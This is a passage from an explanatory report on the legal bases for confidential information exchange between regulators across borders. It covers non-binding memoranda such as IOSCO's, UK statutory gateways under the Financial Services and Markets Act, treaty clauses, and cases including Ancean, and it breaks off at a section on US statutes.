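# Memoranda, statutory gateways and treaty clauses: the legal bases on which regulators exchange confidential information across borders

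## What regulators exchange and what the law must settle

Securities, tax, drug, competition, bank and nuclear authorities all pass unpublished material about companies to their counterparts in other countries. Government AI institutes, which test advanced AI models that companies mostly hand over by agreement, now face the same legal problems. The authority that holds the material usually has a duty to keep it secret, but that duty comes from one country's law. Once the material crosses a border, different rules on secrecy, publicity and court procedure apply.

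### Why one authority holds the data and another wants it

Authorities cannot assess a medicine, a bank or a reactor without confidential information from companies. A drug company seeking approval must show how it makes the product, including the manufacturing steps that competitors would most like to copy. Banks give supervisors access to their loan books, and reactor vendors submit design documents and the supporting safety calculations. The company that supplies such material, called the originating firm, expects the authority to keep it confidential.

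Regulators in different countries often deal with the same product or company. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance on reviews of new reactors says cooperation is meant to widen regulators' experience, reduce each regulator's work and provide the confidence that comes from a second opinion. For example, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) recently assessed the BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) ran their own assessments. ONR reported in *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026) that its counterparts' evaluations had helped it significantly, including a detailed Canadian review of the reliability claimed for the reactor's shutdown systems.

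Officials estimated the saving in the UK at 30% of the review time, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada-US-UK regulatory cooperation*. A CNSC director said that the Canadian assessment took 26 months instead of the typical 32, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. These are the regulators' own estimates, and people who have spent years on a programme have reason to view it favourably. Some saving is still plausible, because a reviewer who can read a finished analysis does not need to commission another.

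Drug regulators also exchange information because a danger that one of them finds in a medicine exists wherever the medicine is sold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) belongs to standing groups with foreign counterparts, which it describes in *International Agreements & Information Sharing*. Members of one group warn each other of expected action on a drug's safety before announcing it, and members of another discuss cancer drugs whose applications are still under review. The FDA argued in 1995 that exchange would also help remove contradictory requirements and needless duplication. In banking, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) explains that information from the country where a bank has local operations helps the home supervisor deal with risks there, and that the home supervisor's knowledge of the whole group can help the host supervisor.

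### Secrets, public access and consent

The FDA's disclosure rules, as published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, define the two kinds of secret that come up most. A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a firm uses to make or process goods. It must result from innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to production. Confidential commercial information is broader and covers valuable data that a business uses and customarily holds in strict confidence. Under these definitions, a method of coating tablets could be a trade secret. An unpublished sales forecast could not be a trade secret, but it could well be confidential commercial information. The FDA groups both kinds of secret with draft regulations, personal data and similar material under the label "non-public information".

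Other regulators define these categories differently. ONR's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2020) with the NRC uses "proprietary information" for both trade secrets and other commercial information, provided that those who have it might gain an unfair commercial advantage over those who do not. The model definition in the IAEA's *Guidelines for Documenting Leveraged Information* covers any non-public commercial information, without that condition. The same document can therefore count as secret for one regulator in an exchange but fall outside the other's definition.

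A freedom-of-information law gives the public a right to see records that public authorities hold, subject to exemptions. FDA's starting point, in the eCFR's *Policy on disclosure of Food and Drug Administration records*, is the "fullest possible disclosure" consistent with, among other things, property rights in trade secrets. Under the eCFR's *Uniform access to records*, a record that FDA properly discloses to one member of the public is in general open to all of them. FDA's rules treat a foreign official as a member of the public unless an exception applies, so sending a file to a foreign counterpart without an exception could open it to everyone. Until 1993 FDA's regulations made no distinction between foreign officials and the public, and as a result, according to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, the agency shared nothing that it considered confidential.

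Consent is the originating firm's permission to pass its information to a named foreign authority. The law does not always require it. FDA may send confidential commercial information abroad with the firm's written authorisation, or without it if the agency determines that a foreign government's possession of the information would serve public health. For trade secrets about manufacturing methods, however, FDA's regulation generally requires the firm's express written authorisation. Under the 2020 nuclear memorandum, the two regulators print a condition of "written consent" on each page of a proprietary document, but this means the consent of the regulator that sent the document, not the firm's. A firm's willingness can still matter in practice where the law does not require its consent. Mike King of the NRC said at the meeting covered by World Nuclear News that cooperation needs the vendor's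 "willingness to share proprietary information".

Authorities that share information usually attach limits. A use restriction limits what the recipient may use the information for. ONR and the NRC, for instance, intend the information they exchange to be used only for peaceful purposes. Other limits govern onward disclosure, which means passing the information to anyone outside the receiving authority.

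### Three devices

A non-binding memorandum is a written understanding between authorities about what they intend to do, and it creates no legal obligation. Both nuclear and securities regulators use such memoranda. The worldwide memorandum for securities regulators comes from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO).

A statutory gateway is a provision of national law that lets an authority disclose information it must otherwise keep secret, to named recipients for named purposes. It is an exception to a non-disclosure statute, which forbids an authority to release information it holds or excuses it from having to. UK financial services legislation contains a well-known gateway. In US drug law, section 708(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA share certain types of trade secret with a foreign government in limited circumstances. The FDA had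 confidentiality arrangements with European regulators from 2003 but could not send them full inspection reports, as the Center for Biosimilars explained in *FDA Agrees to Share Full Inspection Reports With the European Union*. A new agreement in 2017 allowed it to send the reports with the trade secrets left in.

A treaty clause is a confidentiality provision in an agreement that binds states under international law. Tax treaties are the standard example, because the state that receives a taxpayer's data owes the sending state a duty to keep it secret.

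### May the sender disclose, and can the recipient keep the secret?

Every exchange of confidential information between regulators raises two legal questions. The first is whether the sending authority may disclose the information, which depends on its own law. The second is whether the receiving authority can keep it secret. That depends on the receiving authority's law, which the sender does not control.

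A memorandum or other cooperative arrangement does not by itself allow the FDA to share non-public information. The agency also needs a confidentiality commitment from its counterpart, and even that commitment does not oblige either side to share anything. For confidential commercial information, the foreign agency must establish in writing that it has authority to protect the information from public disclosure. It must also promise in writing not to disclose the information unless the firm permits this or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential. The European Medicines Agency and the European Commission's health directorate gave the FDA a document whose title refers to both the "statement of authority" and the commitment. The authority matters because an agency with no suitable exemption in its freedom-of-information law could make the promise in good faith and then be unable to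 keep it.

The IAEA notes that one country's law may require its nuclear regulator to publish information that the law of the country supplying it forbids that country's regulator to make public. Bank supervisors have a more general standard. The Basel Committee's core principles, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 3* (2024), require arrangements with foreign supervisors to reflect the need to protect confidential information.

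A firm that authorises the transfer may remove an obstacle on A's side, but its consent does not change B's freedom-of-information law. The same is true if the firm delivers the material itself. For a joint review of the BWRX-300's safety strategy, the NRC and the CNSC planned for the vendor to give each regulator the key information it had given the other. Under this arrangement, neither regulator needs permission to send the vendor's documents, but each still has to protect the copy it receives.

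Another approach is to leave B with less to protect. FDA may let a visiting foreign scientist see trade secrets on its premises, as part of a joint review or training programme, while FDA keeps physical control of them. According to the IAEA's guidelines, reactor vendors also sometimes want B to have access to information without owning it. But the guidelines also advise B to document what it relied on well enough to work later without A's help, and B may struggle to do that if it never held the papers.

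### Whom an instrument binds

Lawyers and officials often ask whether an arrangement is binding. They also need to specify on whom, because an instrument may bind a state, an agency, an individual official or nobody.

A treaty clause binds the state. If B publishes a file in breach of the clause, B's state is responsible to A's state under international law. Whether an official at B or a judge in B's country must follow the clause depends on that country's constitution and legislation.

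National law can bind the agency that sends the information. FDA's regulation limits what FDA may send, to whom and on what conditions. It does not govern a European agency, so FDA obtains a written commitment before it sends anything. That commitment is chiefly a condition of sending, because the regulation's section on foreign officials contains no penalty for a foreign agency that breaks it.

Other duties bind individuals. Many countries make it an offence for officials to reveal secrets they learn at work. A visiting scientist at FDA signs a personal confidentiality undertaking and gives a written assurance about financial interests in the industry. These duties bind whoever holds the file, but they do not settle what the agency must do when someone with a legal right to the file asks for it.

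Some instruments are not legally binding. In ONR's *Memorandum of Cooperation on Advanced Reactor and Small Modular Reactor Technologies*, signed in March 2024, the UK, US and Canadian regulators declare that the text is not a legally binding agreement and creates no rights or obligations under domestic or international law. The 2020 memorandum between ONR and the NRC has no such declaration, so readers have to infer its legal status from its verbs. Under that memorandum, a regulator that receives proprietary documents "is expected to" respect their privileged nature, while the IAEA's model text has nearly the same sentence with "shall".

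An instrument's label does not show how these senses combine. Confidential information shared under a non-binding memorandum may be well protected if B's own statutes bind B and its staff. It may be poorly protected under a treaty if no national law extends the state's duty to the people who handle the file.

The originating firm is usually not a party to any of these arrangements. Regulators sign the memoranda, states conclude the treaties and legislatures enact the gateways. Under the 2020 nuclear memorandum, a regulator that wrongly shares a proprietary document is expected to notify the regulator that sent it, but the memorandum does not provide for telling the firm. The BWRX-300's vendor did have a say through a steering group with the three regulators and two utilities, which met twice a year, but that is not a legal right. A firm that wants a remedy must look to a contract with A or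 the general law of either country.

### The technical file

Suppose a firm gives authority A a technical file. Part of the file describes a manufacturing process and is a trade secret. The rest is unpublished test results, which are confidential commercial information. A sends the file to authority B abroad, as A's law permits, and B promises to keep it confidential. The file's confidentiality then faces three threats in B's country.

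Suppose regulator B holds a file that a foreign authority supplied, and a journalist requests it under the freedom-of-information law. B is a public authority and the file is one of its records, so B has to release it unless an exemption applies. The exemption may have been written for companies that submit documents to their own regulator, in which case it might not cover a file from a foreign authority.

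A litigant, perhaps one suing the firm over an injury, seeks a court order for the test results to use as evidence. The court has made no promise to A, and it may weigh the litigant's need for evidence against the confidentiality that the two agencies agreed between themselves. If the court grants the order, B faces a legally enforceable demand, as it would if the journalist's request succeeded. B's own law would then require it to break its promise to A.

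Suppose an official at regulator B leaks the firm's process description, which regulator A had sent in confidence. Nobody has made a legally enforceable demand for it, and B's management may have followed every procedure it agreed to, but the firm's competitors can now read it. A's options, and the firm's ability to recover its loss from B, the official or A, will depend partly on whether A sent the file under a memorandum, a statutory gateway or a treaty clause, and partly on what B's law provides for secrets received from abroad.

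## Non-binding memoranda: what they promise and why regulators keep them

A non-binding memorandum does not legally require regulators to keep secret the confidential material they exchange under it. Securities regulators still base their worldwide cooperation on one, and in 2021 they used it for more than 5,500 exchanges of information. Much of its strength comes from national law, because a regulator may sign only after showing that its country's statutes let it share information and protect what it receives.

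### How to recognise a non-binding instrument

A memorandum can look much like a treaty, with numbered articles, signatures and a termination clause. The difference is whether the participants intended to be legally bound. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that works on codifying international law, took up non-binding agreements in 2023 and provisionally adopted five draft conclusions about them in 2026. Santalova sets out their wording in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. Under the fourth, an agreement is not legally binding if the participants did not intend to be bound. They may state their intention in the text. If they do not, lawyers have to establish it case by case from the other evidence as a whole.

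Parties usually state their intention in a disclaimer. Mathias Forteau, the Commission's special rapporteur on the topic, proposed that an express statement be "sufficient" to identify what the parties intended. The Commission weakened this to "normally sufficient". Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained on behalf of the drafting committee that other provisions, such as a clause on settling disputes, might contradict the disclaimer. Some members wanted a disclaimer to create a presumption that the agreement is non-binding, but others objected, and the commentary is to make clear that it does not. The lack of a disclaimer does not make an agreement binding either.

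Where there is no disclaimer, courts look at the wording and the circumstances. Forteau reviewed the cases in a United Nations report (2025). In a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice examined the terms of signed minutes of a meeting and held that they were a binding agreement. It found it unnecessary to ask what the two foreign ministers might have intended. By 2018, in a case between Bolivia and Chile, the Court put intention first but determined it by examining all the evidence objectively. The Court of Justice of the European Communities had taken a similar approach in 2004 to guidelines that the European Commission had concluded with the United States. It held that the parties' intention was in principle decisive, and that the text, confirmed by the negotiating history, showed they had not meant to be bound.

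A document's title is weak evidence of whether it is legally binding. The International Court of Justice, for example, has held that a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia is a treaty. Verbs are better evidence, because drafters conventionally use "shall" and "agree" in treaties, and "will" and "intend" in memoranda. But the tribunal in the South China Sea arbitration found that some statements containing "agree" were political rather than legally binding, because of the surrounding language. So the phrase "is expected to" in the 2020 nuclear memorandum suggests but does not prove that the text is non-binding. Forteau is due to propose a list of such indicators in 2027.

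An agency head's signature also suggests that a text is non-binding, because regulators often have no power to conclude treaties for their state. But the signature is not conclusive, because national practice varies. A French government circular treats administrative arrangements between ministers as binding on the state, while under German and Colombian guidelines, agreements between sub-state authorities create obligations outside international law. The Commission's definition of non-binding agreements expressly covers those made by government agencies. According to Fife, many states have no internal rules on agreements by sub-state entities, and some of these entities have signed without authorisation.

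A contract, unlike a treaty or a memorandum, binds its parties under national law, and a party can sue if the other breaks it. The Commission has left contracts out of its project. But its definition of a non-binding agreement excludes only obligations "under international law", so an agreement could fit the definition and still have effects in a national court. Drafters who want to avoid both international obligations and effects in national courts need a disclaimer that covers both, like the one in the 2024 memorandum between the UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators.

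Regulators might try to make only the confidentiality clause of a memorandum binding, and there are partial precedents for this. Santalova mentions two codes of conduct on maritime security, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code, that are both expressly non-binding except for one provision. Forteau had written that a binding provision automatically turns the whole agreement into a treaty, but after members raised these examples, he said he would address such exceptional cases in the commentary. Until he does, regulators who make only one clause binding risk concluding a treaty that they may have no authority to make.

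A non-binding agreement can still have some legal relevance, for example as evidence of how states understand an existing treaty. Members of the Commission were more cautious about estoppel, the principle that can stop a state from reversing a position that another state has relied on. An authority that sends trade secrets abroad would be unwise to rely on estoppel.

### Reporting to Congress

US agencies may have to report a memorandum even if it is non-binding. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the executive branch to send Congress only binding international agreements. Congress extended the Act in December 2022. Since September 2023, the State Department has also had to report "qualifying non-binding instruments" every month and generally publish them.

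An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee raises it with the State Department in writing. The Act exempts instruments made under defence or intelligence authorities. A routine memorandum between two regulators may well fall below the foreign-policy threshold. A memorandum that qualifies is still non-binding, and the duty to publish applies only to the memorandum, not to the company files that regulators later exchange under it.

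### The IOSCO memorandum, clause by clause

IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), revised in 2012, lets securities regulators help each other investigate offences such as insider dealing and market manipulation. Regulators previously relied on a cumbersome network of bilateral memoranda. The multilateral memorandum had 129 signatories by 2022, and covering every pair of them bilaterally would take 8,256 memoranda.

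Under clause 6(a), the memorandum's provisions "are not intended to create legally binding obligations or supersede domestic laws". Because this disclaimer is not limited to international law, it is hard to read the memorandum as a contract either. The operative clauses mostly use "will", as one would expect in a non-binding text, though under clause 10(b) a regulator "must" get permission before putting information to a new use. Given so clear a disclaimer, that one word is unlikely to change the memorandum's status.

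The signatories represent in clause 6(b) that no domestic secrecy law should prevent them from collecting the listed information or sharing it with each other. This information includes bank and brokerage records, the identity of the people behind a trade and the ownership of companies. Regulators also offer each other documents already in their files and will take or compel statements from witnesses. They do not refuse a request merely because the conduct under investigation would be lawful in their own country.

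Clause 6(e) lists other grounds for refusal. A regulator can decline a request that would require it to break domestic law, that does not follow the memorandum's procedure, or that conflicts with the public interest or essential national interest. It can also decline if its own country has already prosecuted or punished the same people over the same matter, unless the requesting regulator is seeking something different. A regulator that refuses has to give reasons and consult. The public-interest ground is broad enough to let a regulator withhold a file because it doubts that the recipient can protect it.

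Under clause 6(d), the memorandum gives no one except the signatory authorities a right to obtain or suppress information, or to challenge the execution of a request. It does not displace any such rights an originating firm has under national law.

Under clause 10, the receiving authority may use non-public information for the purpose stated in its request and for purposes within the same general framework. These include civil and administrative proceedings, criminal prosecutions and surveillance by self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies with supervisory duties, such as some stock exchanges. Any other use requires the sending authority's permission, and the firm has no say in the decision. The permitted uses include public enforcement proceedings, so a confidential document could be disclosed at a hearing without breaching the memorandum.

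Confidentiality is the subject of clause 11. Both authorities keep the request itself secret, although the sending authority may reveal that it exists if it has to do so to carry it out. The receiving authority will not disclose the non-public material it obtains, apart from the uses that clause 10 allows, unless it faces a legally enforceable demand. If it does, it will:

1. notify the sending authority before complying;
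2. assert whatever appropriate legal exemptions or privileges are available.

It also promises to use its "best efforts" to protect confidentiality. Before passing anything to a self-regulatory organisation, it will make sure that the organisation can and will observe the same limits.

The promise about legally enforceable demands is modest. The clause sets no minimum notice period, so a warning on the morning of release would satisfy its wording. It does not expressly require the receiving authority to appeal against an order, and an authority can assert only exemptions that its own law already contains. The sending authority gains a chance to object, but only if there is time and the receiving country's procedure allows it.

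A signatory can leave with 30 days' notice. Under clause 16(d), the confidentiality clause still covers information it has already obtained. This is sensible, since a regulator could otherwise collect files and then withdraw from its promises about them, but those promises remain non-binding after it leaves.

### What the 2016 version adds

IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2016) keeps essentially the same disclaimer. Most of its additions concern the help regulators can ask for.

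| Matter | 2002 memorandum, as revised in 2012 | 2016 Enhanced memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' working papers | Not listed | Listed |
| Witnesses | Statements, and sworn testimony where the law permits | Also compelled physical attendance |
| Freezing of assets | Not listed | Where the law permits; otherwise help in using other legal procedures |
| Telephone and internet subscriber records, recorded calls | Not listed | Available from signatories with the necessary powers |
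| Acknowledging a request | No deadline | Seven working days |
| Permission for a new use | Required | Required in writing |
| Notice of a legally enforceable demand | Given by the receiving authority | Given by whichever authority receives the demand |

The last change closes a small gap in the duty to give notice of demands for confidential material. A journalist or litigant might ask the sending authority, rather than the requesting one, for the foreign regulator's request and the correspondence about it. The 2002 text makes those papers confidential but requires only the requesting authority to give notice of a demand. The 2016 text requires both authorities to give notice.

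The use restriction in the 2002 memorandum covers only material supplied in response to a request. The 2016 version also specifies that a regulator may use information volunteered by another regulator to investigate violations of its securities laws or to enforce them. Neither version creates new powers. IOSCO's *Resolution on the Implementation of the Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2017) divides signatories into two tiers according to their powers under national law. Those that cannot obtain the telephone and internet records join the second tier.

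### Admission depends on domestic law

To join the 2002 memorandum, an applicant answers nine questions about its legal powers and supplies copies of the laws that support each answer. It must show that it, or another body in its country, can obtain transaction records and take statements. It must also show that it can pass the results to foreign regulators, even when it has no interest of its own in the case. The seventh question covers secrecy and blocking laws, and the ninth covers the confidentiality of what the applicant receives from abroad.

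The answer to the ninth question contains what a sending authority most needs to know about a recipient. According to IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a full answer covers the secrecy rules for staff, the penalties for breaking them, and which other domestic authorities could gain access to foreign information and on what terms. The applicant also explains whether it may face legally enforceable demands for information and what protections it could assert against them.

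A team of regulators with enforcement experience checks an applicant's answers and reports to a screening group, which makes a recommendation. Three IOSCO chairs then decide. If they find that the applicant lacks a power, they identify the provision it cannot meet, and the applicant can ask IOSCO's Board to review the decision. A regulator that falls short may commit to seeking the missing legislation, and IOSCO then places it on a separate list until it qualifies. IOSCO leaves the form of the new law to the country.

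In effect, a non-binding document has led countries to pass laws. A regulator that wants to join can also show its legislature the screening group's findings as evidence of which powers are missing.

The reviewers verify that the applicant has the necessary legal authority, but not how well it keeps secrets in practice. IOSCO also warns applicants that neither the reviewers nor the decision-makers are experts in interpreting the applicants' legislation. A weak exemption, or one that the national courts interpret narrowly, could therefore pass the review.

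*International Cooperation in Securities Law Enforcement* (2004), a training-course outline by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), similarly describes regulators' underlying legal authority as the most important factor in whether cooperation is possible. The SEC often cooperated with foreign regulators with which it had no memorandum, for example in Austria, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. It had also obtained statutory protection for foreign records, because US freedom-of-information law might make other regulators wary of sending them.

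Although the powers to exchange information come from statute, a memorandum settles in advance how to make a request, how the recipient may use the answer, and what the recipient will do if someone demands the material. The SEC staff also valued the negotiations, in which each side learned about the other's needs and capabilities. Regulators can sign a memorandum themselves, without asking their governments to conclude a treaty.

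### Pressure in place of legal sanctions

No court enforces the IOSCO memorandum, but its signatories monitor each other through a group to which they all belong. A signatory can complain to the group that another has become less willing or able to meet its provisions. The group may then recommend extra time to comply, a full peer review, public notice of non-compliance, or suspension or termination of membership. The three chairs who decide on admission also decide on these measures, after giving the regulator concerned a hearing.

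These procedures suit cases where a regulator persistently refuses requests or its legislature has taken away its powers. They are less suited to a single leak, because the trigger is a "demonstrated change" in willingness or ability. A regulator could lose one file through carelessness and still be willing and legally able to protect the rest.

Reciprocity probably matters more from day to day. When the SEC decides whether to use its investigative powers for a foreign regulator, US law requires it to consider whether that regulator has agreed to help in return. IOSCO says many other jurisdictions also consider a requesting authority's willingness to cooperate. A regulator known for handling confidential information carelessly can expect its counterparts to send less of it, or to send it more slowly.

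IOSCO has also put pressure on members that did not sign. CLMR's *IOSCO Reinforces Standard on Cross-Border Cooperation* (2013) reports a resolution that called for gradually restricting their opportunities to influence key decisions. By 2022, a securities regulator had to be a signatory to qualify for ordinary (full) membership. This kind of pressure depends on having an organisation that regulators want to belong to, so two agencies with only a bilateral memorandum cannot use it on each other.

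### Does the memorandum work?

The number of exchanges under the memorandum rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021, according to an IOSCO release carried by Mondo Visione. Some of this growth reflects wider membership, but exchanges per signatory also rose. The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year, so there were no more than about seven exchanges per signatory in 2003, compared with more than 40 in 2021.

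Some of the growth may also be requests that used to go through other channels. The SEC alone made 309 requests to foreign regulators in the 2003 fiscal year and responded to 344, several times the total under the IOSCO memorandum in 2003. So regulators were already exchanging a good deal of information by other means. The figures show that regulators find the memorandum useful, but they do not measure how much cooperation would have happened without it or how many requests received a full answer.

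Two economic studies come closer to measuring an effect. Because regulators signed in different years, both studies could compare those that had joined with those that had not. Roger Silvers, in *Cross-Border Cooperation between Securities Regulators* (2020), found that SEC enforcement against foreign companies listed in the United States increased after their home regulators joined, and that the companies' shares became easier to trade. Mark Lang, Mark Maffett, James Omartian and Silvers, in *Regulatory Cooperation and Foreign Portfolio Investment* (2020), found that cross-border investment rose when the memorandum linked the regulators concerned.

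These results are good evidence that cooperation under a non-binding text can have real effects. The memorandum's effects are harder to separate from those of the statutes that support it, because some countries had to change their laws to sign. The outcomes measured were enforcement, trading and investment, and any of these could rise even if regulators protected the exchanged files poorly.

Pierre-Hugues Verdier's *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) is more sceptical. Verdier argued that regulators answer to domestic politics and that their networks have little power to monitor or punish members. They can therefore coordinate when members' interests align, but they struggle when cooperation creates winners and losers or when a member would gain by breaking its commitments.

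IOSCO's admission test and monitoring group partly answer Verdier's objection. Securities regulators also share an interest in catching fraud, and each expects to need the others' help, so theirs is a relatively easy case. Confidentiality is harder to maintain when a domestic court or newspaper wants the file. The receiving authority bears the burden of resisting, while most of the benefit goes to a foreign agency and a foreign firm. The objection seems strongest here, and neither the request numbers nor the two studies answer it.

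### What binds authority B?

Suppose A sent the technical file, with its trade secret and unpublished test results, under a memorandum worded like IOSCO's. The memorandum itself does not legally bind B, whose duties come from its own country's law.

If a journalist requests the file, B should warn A and assert any exemption that fits. If B still has to release the file, or a court orders it to hand over the test results, B has not breached the memorandum, which makes an exception for legally enforceable demands. A therefore has no claim, even though the firm has lost its secret.

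The leak is different, because no exception in the memorandum covers it. B has failed to do what it said it would, but A cannot sue on the memorandum. A can complain and send less information in future. The official who leaked the process description may face a penalty, but only if B's national law penalises such leaks and covers information received from abroad. The firm has no rights under the memorandum, and B has not promised to tell the firm what happened.

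A would therefore be wise to ask B IOSCO's ninth question before sending anything. Within IOSCO, other regulators have already checked the answer. Under an ordinary bilateral memorandum, A may have to check for itself which of B's laws protect a foreign file, who else in B's country can obtain it, and what happens to an official who discloses it.

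## Statutory gateways: permission to send and protection for what is received

Legislatures usually write statutory gateways and non-disclosure statutes as separate provisions, and not every non-disclosure statute covers files received from abroad. A country can therefore give its regulators broad power to send files but provide weak protection for the files they receive from abroad, or the reverse.

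### The UK ban on disclosure

Section 348 of the UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* forbids financial regulators from disclosing confidential information without consent. Information is confidential if it relates to the business or other affairs of any person and a regulator received it for its functions under the Act. This definition is much wider than the FDA's definitions of trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It covers information with no commercial value, whether the firm volunteered it or had to hand it over.

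The ban does not cover information that has become public through a disclosure that section 348 allows, so a leak does not end the protection. Regulators may also publish summaries, such as industry-wide totals, from which nobody could work out anything about a particular person.

The ban applies to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Secretary of State. It also applies to their current and former employees, their contractors, and the auditors and experts they instruct. Anyone who obtains the information from them, directly or indirectly, must keep it confidential too.

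Lifting the ban may require consent from both whoever gave the regulator the information and the person it concerns. If a foreign authority sent the FCA a file about a bank, the FCA would need consent from both the authority and the bank to publish it. This gives the originating firm more protection than the 2020 nuclear memorandum, which requires only the consent of the regulator that sent the document.

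As this example suggests, section 348 also protects foreign files if the FCA receives them for its functions under the Act. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Confidential Information) (Bank of England)* order (2001) extends the ban and its exceptions to information that overseas regulators supply to the Bank of England for certain functions.

### Which overseas bodies may receive it

The gateway in section 349 lets a regulator disclose confidential information without consent if the disclosure would help someone carry out a public function and Treasury regulations permit it. Public functions include similar functions under foreign law, so the Treasury can also permit disclosure to authorities abroad.

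It did so in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001*. Some of these gateways are very wide. Under regulation 3, the FCA may disclose information to any person if this helps it do its own job. Regulation 4 permits disclosure to any person for a criminal investigation "whether in the United Kingdom or elsewhere".

The usual gateway for helping a foreign body do its job is regulation 12, which permits disclosure only to listed bodies and only for the functions listed beside them. In 2001, the part of the list for authorities outside Europe had two entries, both for regulators. The current version, in Better Regulation's *Schedule 1, Part 3*, also includes financial intelligence units, deposit guarantee schemes and the authorities that deal with failing banks. Foreign central banks appear elsewhere in the schedule.

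Regulation 9 adds conditions for some information, mostly the kinds that EU directives used to govern. Before the FCA or the Bank of England can send it to the overseas bodies in that part of the list, one of the following must apply:

- A cooperation agreement of the kind described in the relevant EU directive provides for the disclosure.
- The disclosure complies with data protection law on transfers abroad and is necessary under the rules on managers of alternative investment funds.
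- The information concerns plans for rescuing or winding down a failing bank, and the recipient is a foreign authority responsible for such work. The Bank of England must consider the recipient's secrecy rules at least equivalent to its own. The recipient must need the information for that work and use it for nothing else.

Before disclosing information about a bank's rescue or winding-down, the sender must also assess the possible effects, including those on commercial interests.

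The first condition gives memoranda a legal role. The FCA notes in *Agreements with overseas regulators* that certain regulatory frameworks require memoranda. A memorandum that creates no legal obligation between two regulators can therefore make a disclosure lawful.

None of these gateways obliges the FCA to send anything, because the regulations only "permit" disclosure. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The FSA and Requests for Assistance from Overseas Regulators*, a separate provision of the Act required the FCA's predecessor to take the steps it considered appropriate to cooperate with similar regulators abroad. That wording left the regulator free to refuse a particular request.

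### Use restrictions after disclosure

A regulator can attach conditions on use when it discloses information. Under regulation 7, the recipient may not breach those conditions unless the regulator agrees. This rule does not apply if the recipient is the FCA, the Bank of England, the Treasury or the Secretary of State.

The sender has to impose these conditions itself. It has good reason to do so because Regulation 12 also permits a listed body to pass information to anyone if this helps the body perform its listed functions. UK law would therefore allow a foreign regulator that received a file without conditions to show it to an outside expert or another firm as part of an investigation.

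UK regulators cannot freely pass on some of the information they receive. If a foreign authority sends the FCA information about financial markets under a cooperation agreement and marks it as not for disclosure, that instruction has force in UK law. Under regulation 9, the FCA needs the authority's express consent to pass the information to most of the listed bodies, although central banks and some other monetary authorities are exempt.

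### Ancean: a fence around the whole authority

The courts recently had to decide whether section 348 also limits what a regulator does with information internally. The FCA had refused a firm, Ancean, permission for activities including advising on mortgages and insurance. Ancean challenged the refusal in the Upper Tribunal and gave the FCA 54 documents to support its case. Another FCA team was pursuing former officers of SVS Securities, a failed investment firm that Ancean's director had once run. The FCA wanted to let that team read the documents, partly because it had a duty to give the former officers any material that might help them.

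Ancean refused consent. It relied on a common-law rule that a party who obtains documents through litigation may not use them for another purpose without the court's permission. In the Upper Tribunal's *Ancean Limited v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), Judge Rupert Jones rejected the argument, holding that sections 348 and 349 and the 2001 regulations form a complete code that displaces any such rule. He described section 348 as a "ringfencing" rule. It stops information from leaving the FCA, but every team inside the FCA may use it for any of the authority's public functions. The regulations also let the FCA disclose Ancean's documents in the other proceedings if they were relevant.

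The judge also ruled against Ancean for two other reasons. Ancean had chosen which documents to submit, whereas the common-law rule covers only documents that a party is compelled to produce. The judge would also have given the FCA permission if it had needed it.

The decision concerned a domestic firm's documents. If its reasoning also applies to files from abroad, neither section 348 nor regulation 7, which exempts the FCA, would stop the FCA from using a file for a purpose the sending authority had ruled out. The sender's restriction on use would then depend mainly on the memorandum, although the ban on disclosure is statutory.

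### A lawful disclosure that became public

Information can also become public without anyone breaking the rules. In November 2015 the UK tax authority, HMRC, asked the FCA for confidential information about a firm that was appealing against a tax assessment. The FCA supplied it on 21 December for "intelligence only". The next day HMRC asked to use it as evidence, and the FCA agreed. The FCA did not consult the firm either time.

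The firm objected to the evidence at the tax tribunal. The judge found the information irrelevant and decided the appeal in the firm's favour, but the published decision mentioned it. The firm said this had permanently damaged its reputation. It accepted that the FCA had the power to disclose the information, but complained that the FCA should have asked for its views first.

In the Office of the Complaints Commissioner's *Complaint against the Financial Conduct Authority* (2017), the commissioner, Antony Townsend, rejected the complaint and accepted the FCA's view that it had no duty to consult a firm before using a gateway. However, the FCA's internal guidance included a fairness test, which considered whether the firm could respond before the recipient relied on the information. Here the firm could argue its case before an independent tribunal. The FCA also gave weight to its regular dealings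 with HMRC and their memorandum on exchanging data.

That reasoning is less reassuring if the recipient is abroad, because the firm may not have the same chance to object in a foreign court, even if the FCA has an equally good relationship with the foreign regulator. Once a lawful disclosure has made information public, section 348 no longer protects it.

The FCA also told the commissioner that it believes it cannot rely on section 348 to refuse disclosure if a gateway is available and the recipient has legal powers to compel the information. On this interpretation, which Townsend considered reasonable, the FCA can in effect be obliged to use a gateway that looks optional.

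Firms have slightly more protection for some reports they give the FCA voluntarily. According to the law firm Allen & Overy's *Full disclosure*, under FCA guidance the regulator will normally notify the firm and let it comment before passing such a report on.

### Three US statutes side by side

A general US criminal law bars officials from disclosing trade secrets and confidential business data without legal authority. Congress has written separate gateways for individual agencies and separate protections for the information they receive from abroad.

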